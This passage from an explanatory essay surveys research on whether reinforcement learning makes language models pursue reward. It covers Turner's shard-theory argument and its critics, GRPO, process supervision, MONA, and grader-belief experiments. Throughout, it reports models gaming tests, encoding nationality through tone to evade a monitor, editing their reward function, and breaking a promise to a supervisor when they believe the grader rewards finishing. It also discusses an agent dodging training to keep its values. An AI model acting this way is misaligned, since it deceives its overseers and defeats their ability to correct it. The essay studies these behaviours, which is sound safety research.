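Suppose all the weights are 0. If a "juice" feature is active and a "this brings reward" feature isn't, "juice" gains 0.05 and "this brings reward" gains nothing, as Turner's story predicts. If both are active, both gain 0.05. The thought of reward had no effect on the decision to drink, because its weight was 0, but it can influence the next decision simply because it was present during this one.

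Now suppose three features are active, with weights of 0, 0 and −1. The third, which might be "I'm already full", made drinking less likely. The weights total −1, so p is about 0.27, and each weight gains 0.1 × 0.73, or about 0.073. Even the third weight rises, to about −0.93. The update raises every weight that could have made drinking more likely in this situation, whether or not it had done so. The probability of drinking in the same situation rises from 27% to 31%.

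Turner corrected his essay on this point on 15 November 2022. He had originally written that, in policy gradient methods, reward reinforces the computations that came before it. "This is not true in general," he wrote, and changed the text to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. He had also claimed that an agent that doesn't think about reward before receiving it can't become a reward optimizer. In the new version, he allowed that training could connect an existing prediction of reward to an action and so create a new motive, but he called this only one of the ways values could form.

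What a learner comes to value depends a lot on whether it already represents reward when training begins. In 2022 Turner asked why a beginner would think "putting trash away will lead to reward" any more than it would think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue". That is a fair point about a network that starts from random weights, but a language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about rewards and AI training before its reinforcement learning starts. Turner added in 2025 that he hadn't understood this when he wrote the essay, and that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts".

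### Agents that plan

Turner narrowed the essay again on 18 September 2023, adding a note that it was about model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO. A model-free method adjusts the policy without learning to predict what actions will lead to. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that this restriction left out the most important systems, and that the essay's claim failed even for model-free methods.

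Gwern's example of a planning system is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Its neural network estimates how good a position is, and its search looks ahead through possible moves. Given enough time, the search would reach the ends of games and replace the network's estimates with actual results. Gwern therefore regards the network as a shortcut for a calculation whose target is reward. As evidence, he cites Go programs that gave up territory when they were ahead. Their reward depended on winning, not on the margin, so they played for the safest win.

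Turner replied that AlphaZero's network had learned from past rewards, so the system as a whole might be pursuing something that had correlated with reward, such as winning or capturing pieces. He would agree with Gwern about a system that relied mainly on searching directly over reward. Gwern has the stronger argument about capturing pieces, since search can discover when a capture is a mistake. But the example can't show whether AlphaZero is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. In Go the reward is for winning, and no legal move alters the scoring, so pursuing reward and pursuing wins would lead to the same moves.

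Gwern's other argument is that model-free training can produce a planner inside the network. A simple network trained to choose between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward, will learn to pull left. If the levers then swap, it will keep pulling left until further training slowly changes its weights. Now suppose a network with memory also receives a record of its recent rewards, and the same method trains it while the levers swap from time to time. After a swap, the trained network will pull the wrong lever a few times and then switch, even if its weights no longer change. The training method has no model of the levers, but it has produced a network that behaves as if it had one and used it to get reward.

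This is a good argument against inferring what a trained network does from the kind of algorithm that trained it. It is less damaging to Turner's main claim, because he accepted that reward can become an agent's target and denied that this was the default. Also, the network with memory learned to follow reward because its task required it to track which lever produced reward. It might or might not choose a reward that came without pulling a lever.

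### Does training favour the pursuit of reward?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, made the strongest case against Turner in comments on the essay. He argued that an agent that understands the world well will usually get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should tend to produce the reward-seeking policy. The two policies would get the same reward only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which would take extraordinary effort from designers.

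The small policy shows how this could happen. With a baseline of 0.5, an unrewarded drink lowers the weights. If some pouches are empty, the "juice" feature still responds to every pouch, while "this brings reward" responds only to full ones. Both weights start at 0, and a drink from a full pouch adds 0.025 to each. An attempt to drink from an empty pouch then lowers the "juice" weight by about 0.025 and leaves the other unchanged. After many pouches, "this brings reward" has most of the influence. A feature for full pouches would have done equally well, though, so the empty pouches rule out a crude "juice" motive but don't show that the motive that replaces it must be about reward.

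Chan thinks such alternatives will run out as training covers more kinds of tasks, because fewer things will correlate with reward in all of them, giving an advantage to agents that aim at reward directly. Turner had already raised a version of this argument. If an agent trains on both mazes and sonnets, both tasks might reinforce its thoughts about reward, while only the mazes reinforce its maze-solving habits. But he pointed out that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the tasks.

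Turner replied to Christiano that a policy's higher reward is a reason for training to find it but doesn't show how training would get there. Agents often miss ways to get more reward. A game-playing program, for example, is unlikely to discover a huge bonus that requires 300 precise actions in a row. Christiano didn't think his argument needed such a discovery, because small differences between doing the task and getting reward arise all the time. When people rate an AI system's answers, for instance, the system can almost always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that a slight advantage might not be decisive, because many training methods also push networks towards simpler solutions, which could favour a different motive.

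Turner's other reply was that a capable agent might protect the values it already has. For example, an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1 each, might come to a maze containing a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. If it predicts that eating the blueberry would train it to want blueberries, it can avoid that training by staying out of the maze. One commenter objected that an agent able to predict all this could also predict the reward of 100, and would go and get it. That objection assumes the agent's plans aim at reward, which is the point in dispute. But Turner's reply is also incomplete, because it explains how an agent keeps its values only once it is sophisticated enough to defend them, and doesn't explain what it will value by then.

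In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a model of selection that allows several answers. In their model, a motive gains influence over the finished system if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Redwood's follow-up, *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), describes three kinds of motive that would do about equally well by this standard. A *fitness-seeker* wants influence over how the deployed system behaves, or something that leads almost directly to that influence, such as reward. A *schemer* wants the same influence as a means to some further goal. A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motives that together happen to produce the same behaviour, and a collection of shards would be one example.

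All three behave almost identically in training, so selection doesn't favor any of them. Which one training produces depends on what Redwood Research calls "implicit priors", the other properties that make training more likely to arrive at one motive than another. A single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage because more situations reinforce it, as with Turner's mazes and sonnets. In the small policy, "juice" and "this brings reward" start with equal weights and gain equally whenever both are active. If they are always active together in training, their weights will stay equal however many rewards the agent gets, and its training record can't show what it would do if it had to choose between them.

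## How is credit assigned in language model training, and does it shape what models pursue?

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats each token as an action, so a solution to a hard maths problem can contain tens of thousands of actions but receive only one score. *Outcome supervision* trains the model on a judgement of the final result only, while *process supervision* trains it on judgements of the individual steps.

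### One score for the whole answer

A widely used form of outcome supervision is GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, a policy gradient method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO gets its baseline from a value function, which for language models is usually a second network about as large as the first. GRPO drops that network. The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, and the group's average serves as the baseline:

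advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

Every token in an answer then gets that answer's advantage. If the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each token of the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each token of the others gets about −0.58. If the correct answer contains a wrong step that a later mistake happened to cancel, training makes that wrong step more likely. Training also makes correct early steps less likely if the answer went wrong afterwards.

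As with any policy gradient, the average update assigns credit more accurately than individual updates do. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a certain bad step, and 20% of those are correct, compared with 30% of the rest. Over many samples, answers with the bad step have an average advantage of about −0.12, so the step becomes rarer. But each correct answer that contains the step reinforces it, with an advantage about 15 times as large as that average, which is why the method needs so many samples. *VeriGate* (2026) also notes that if all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero, so the question provides no training signal.

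Although GRPO is crude, it works very well when a program can check the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model generated 16 answers per question and was rewarded only for correctness and format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, even though some answers ran to tens of thousands of tokens and nobody had graded the individual steps.

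### Marking the steps

A correct final answer can still rest on bad reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this happened on grade-school maths problems. They trained one model to imitate solutions written by people, and another on whichever of its own solutions reached the right answer. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% and 23.5%. But among solutions with correct answers, human raters found a wrong step in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's. These last two figures are rough because the raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

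The same study found that a reward model, a network that scores answers, can learn to judge individual steps from labels that only mark the final answer right or wrong. Uesato and colleagues trained one to predict from each step whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the labels it was trained on, so it had done part of the credit assignment itself. A language model trained against these predictions made a reasoning error in only 5.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer.

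OpenAI tried process supervision on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), paying people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition maths problems. The researchers used the labels to train a reward model based on GPT-4. This model scored each solution by the estimated probability that every step was correct. When it scored many solutions to each of 500 test problems, the top-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and maths exams the figure was 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

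Those two reward models had different training data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller comparison that used identical solutions. Lightman and colleagues attributed the gain to easier credit assignment. Their labellers stopped at the first mistake, so for a wrong solution the only extra information was the location of that mistake. But the experiment tested only how well the reward model could choose among finished solutions, and did not use it to train the model that wrote them.

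DeepSeek did try training with step-level reward models, but set them aside for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a model in training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. The two results are compatible. DeepSeek agreed that step scores were good for ranking finished answers, where the model can't adapt to the scorer as it continually does in training. DeepSeek saw the same problem with reward models that judge whole answers. It used them for questions without checkable answers, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in R1's final stage.

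### Tasks with many turns

Interest in finer-grained credit assignment has returned as models have begun working as agents that browse websites, run programs and edit files. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 56 methods for assigning credit in language models from January 2024 to July 2026, and 31 of them were for agents or for both agents and reasoning. In one software engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such an agent makes one bad tool call on the third turn and fails, a single score for the whole attempt penalises dozens of good actions as much as the bad one.

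One family of methods assigns credit by sampling continuations from intermediate points. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in six of ten continuations from the end of step 3, but in only one of ten from the end of step 4. Step 4 has lowered the chance of success from about 60% to 10%, so it gets a credit of −0.5. This requires no human labels or judgment about whether the step looks right, but it does require many extra samples. Other methods train models to score each step or turn, or start from the outcome and estimate how it would have differed had the agent acted differently.

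Sampling continuations works for a maths problem because the text so far is nearly all there is to restore. But an agent may have deleted a file or changed a database, and restoring the conversation doesn't undo that. Zhang proves that comparing two actions from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them, as long as everything afterwards follows the same rules. It may be impossible to tell from logs alone even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, an agent might use tool A on some days and tool B on others, depending on something the log doesn't record, and succeed every time. The logs would be the same whether A would have worked every day and B only on the days the agent chose it, or the reverse.

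Zhang did not rank the methods, because their tests differ too much to compare. Of the 42 methods Zhang examined more closely, 32 tried to address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps, which DeepSeek also complained about.

### Limiting credit for safety

Lightman and colleagues also hoped process supervision would make models safer. Outcome supervision rewards whatever produces a good-looking result, including methods that people would reject if they saw them. Rewarding steps that people endorse should make models less likely to learn such methods.

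Even when each step has its own reward, ordinary reinforcement learning also credits it with the rewards that come later. A model can then learn to take an innocent-looking step that makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) blocks this by crediting each step only with its own reward, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. To encourage useful planning, that reward can include an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The model can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps the overseer expects to be useful.

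In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they were thorough, and a second for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass, and its code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. MONA used the same rewards but passed no credit from the coding step back to the test-writing step. The model trained this way earned less reward in training but wrote better code.

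In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the model learned to convey it through tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more sceptically than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. With MONA, nationality no longer affected the decisions.

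MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognise, so Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems. The approval also has to be independent of what happens next. When the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision, the model went back to conveying nationality.

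### Same behaviour, different lessons

MONA changes which behaviour gets reinforced. Shard theory also predicts that the reasons behind a behaviour matter, so reinforcing only good behaviour could still strengthen a bad motive. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal and colleagues, August 2025) tested a version of this prediction that Turner had suggested.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the supplied tests was wrong, so that only code written specially for that test could pass them all. In a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, they told it to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, removed the prompt, and trained the model on the remaining 146 examples. It then cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind than it had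 before training. A copy trained on honest solutions with the prompt still in place cheated less.

The reasoning the model wrote before its solutions probably explains this. In half of the examples, the model mentioned the tests, and in 32% it said it intended to pass them. Without the prompt, nothing in the input called for such reasoning, so training taught the model to think about passing tests unprompted. Training on the same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. In every model, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it.

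Turner counted the result as a win for the view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action, but the experiment tested less than that. The model was trained to reproduce text that included the written reasoning, so it's not surprising that it produced more of that reasoning. As one commenter pointed out, rewarding an answer could still strengthen different hidden computations from the ones that produced it, which is close to the correction Turner made to his own essay in 2022. The team also used supervised training on selected answers instead of reinforcement learning, and had not tried training on the solutions without the reasoning. The experiment did show that a model can learn the wrong lesson even when every outcome is labeled correctly.

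In inoculation prompting, the trainer lets a model misbehave but adds an instruction that asks for the misbehaviour. For example, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses an instruction that the model's code "should only work on the provided test case". A model that writes such code is following instructions, so the update is less likely to strengthen a general willingness to cheat.

Anthropic applied inoculation prompting to a more worrying problem in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Models that had learned to game their training tasks also misbehaved more on prompts unlike those tasks, and inoculation prompting reduced this effect. This is better evidence than the coding experiment that the meaning of an action during training affects what the model becomes, but it doesn't identify the motive that training created.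 Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) that inoculated models can still generalise badly. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

### Is gaming a test the same as wanting reward?

By 2025 language models were gaming tests often enough that people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He answered that December that they were confusing *specification gaming* with reward optimization. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a task in an unintended way, as when a model writes code to fit the tests. A reward optimizer would care about the reward itself, and might overwrite the program that calculates it. Turner's 2022 essay was about reward optimization, and he thought nearly all the cheating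 people had observed was specification gaming.

Turner's main evidence was Anthropic's 2024 study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, which trained Claude on increasingly serious kinds of gaming and then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. Claude did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This low rate is evidence against a strong general drive to tamper, but a model could act for the sake of reward without editing its reward function. Turner accepted that nobody knew how to test for that reliably, since different motives can produce the same behaviour.

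The two can also be hard to tell apart. One commenter described a model that was asked to make a program faster and instead changed the timer to report zero. Another replied that a timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward calculation, not the reward itself. By that standard, a model could corrupt every input to its reward calculation and still not count as a reward optimizer.

Turner did raise his estimate of the risk, partly because language models already know about reward when their reinforcement learning begins. They have also read many stories in which clever AI systems seek reward, and might come to act the part. He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimizer, and set out what would prove him wrong. A published study would have to show a system that

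- chooses more reward without a finished task over a finished task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings;
- came to do so through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximise reward; and
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

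The last condition is stricter than his 2022 definition. An agent that always preferred reward to finishing its task, but never interfered with the reward signal, would be a reward optimizer by that definition but would not refute the prediction.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published a way to distinguish motives that look the same in training. Højmark and colleagues measured *reward-seeking*, which they define as acting on beliefs about what the grader (whatever scores the model's output) rewards. If a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs, changing them should change the behaviour.

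A statement in the prompt wouldn't be a fair test, because capable models often suspect that such statements are tricks. The team instead trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing a loop in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The team's summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the result as

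grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f − rate of style f when the grader prefers the alternative

In both cases the other authority prefers the opposite of what the grader prefers. If the first copy uses style f 70% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. Without this conflict between authorities, a model might adopt a style just because the documents kept mentioning it, or because it assumed that users wanted it too.

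The team applied this to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, though the trend was stronger on some than on others. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, developers and a fictional EU regulation against one another. This makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later copies were better at absorbing the documents.

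The measure also worked on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to game tests, and the trained model's average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Redwood had also trained Kimi K2.5 in the same way. Its gap changed much less, but Redwood had already judged that this model had learned the habit more weakly.

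The most worrying result came from a test of honesty in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then couldn't finish its task without it.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

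The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late copy's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. The 87% rate was close to the copy's rate before it read any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

Nobody had trained o3 to follow graders, yet its beliefs about the grader influenced its behavior more as training went on, and could outweigh its developers' wishes. This counts against Turner's 2022 expectation that reward would be a minor motive for most capable agents. It fits his 2025 view better, because o3 had been trained on text about graders and rewards before its reinforcement learning began.

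However, it doesn't meet his criteria. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. To please the grader, the models changed their coding style or broke a promise, but the tests didn't measure whether they would interfere with the grading. In the promise test, the model also didn't have to choose between reward and finishing the task, because the grader that gave it a reason to break its promise was rewarding it for finishing.
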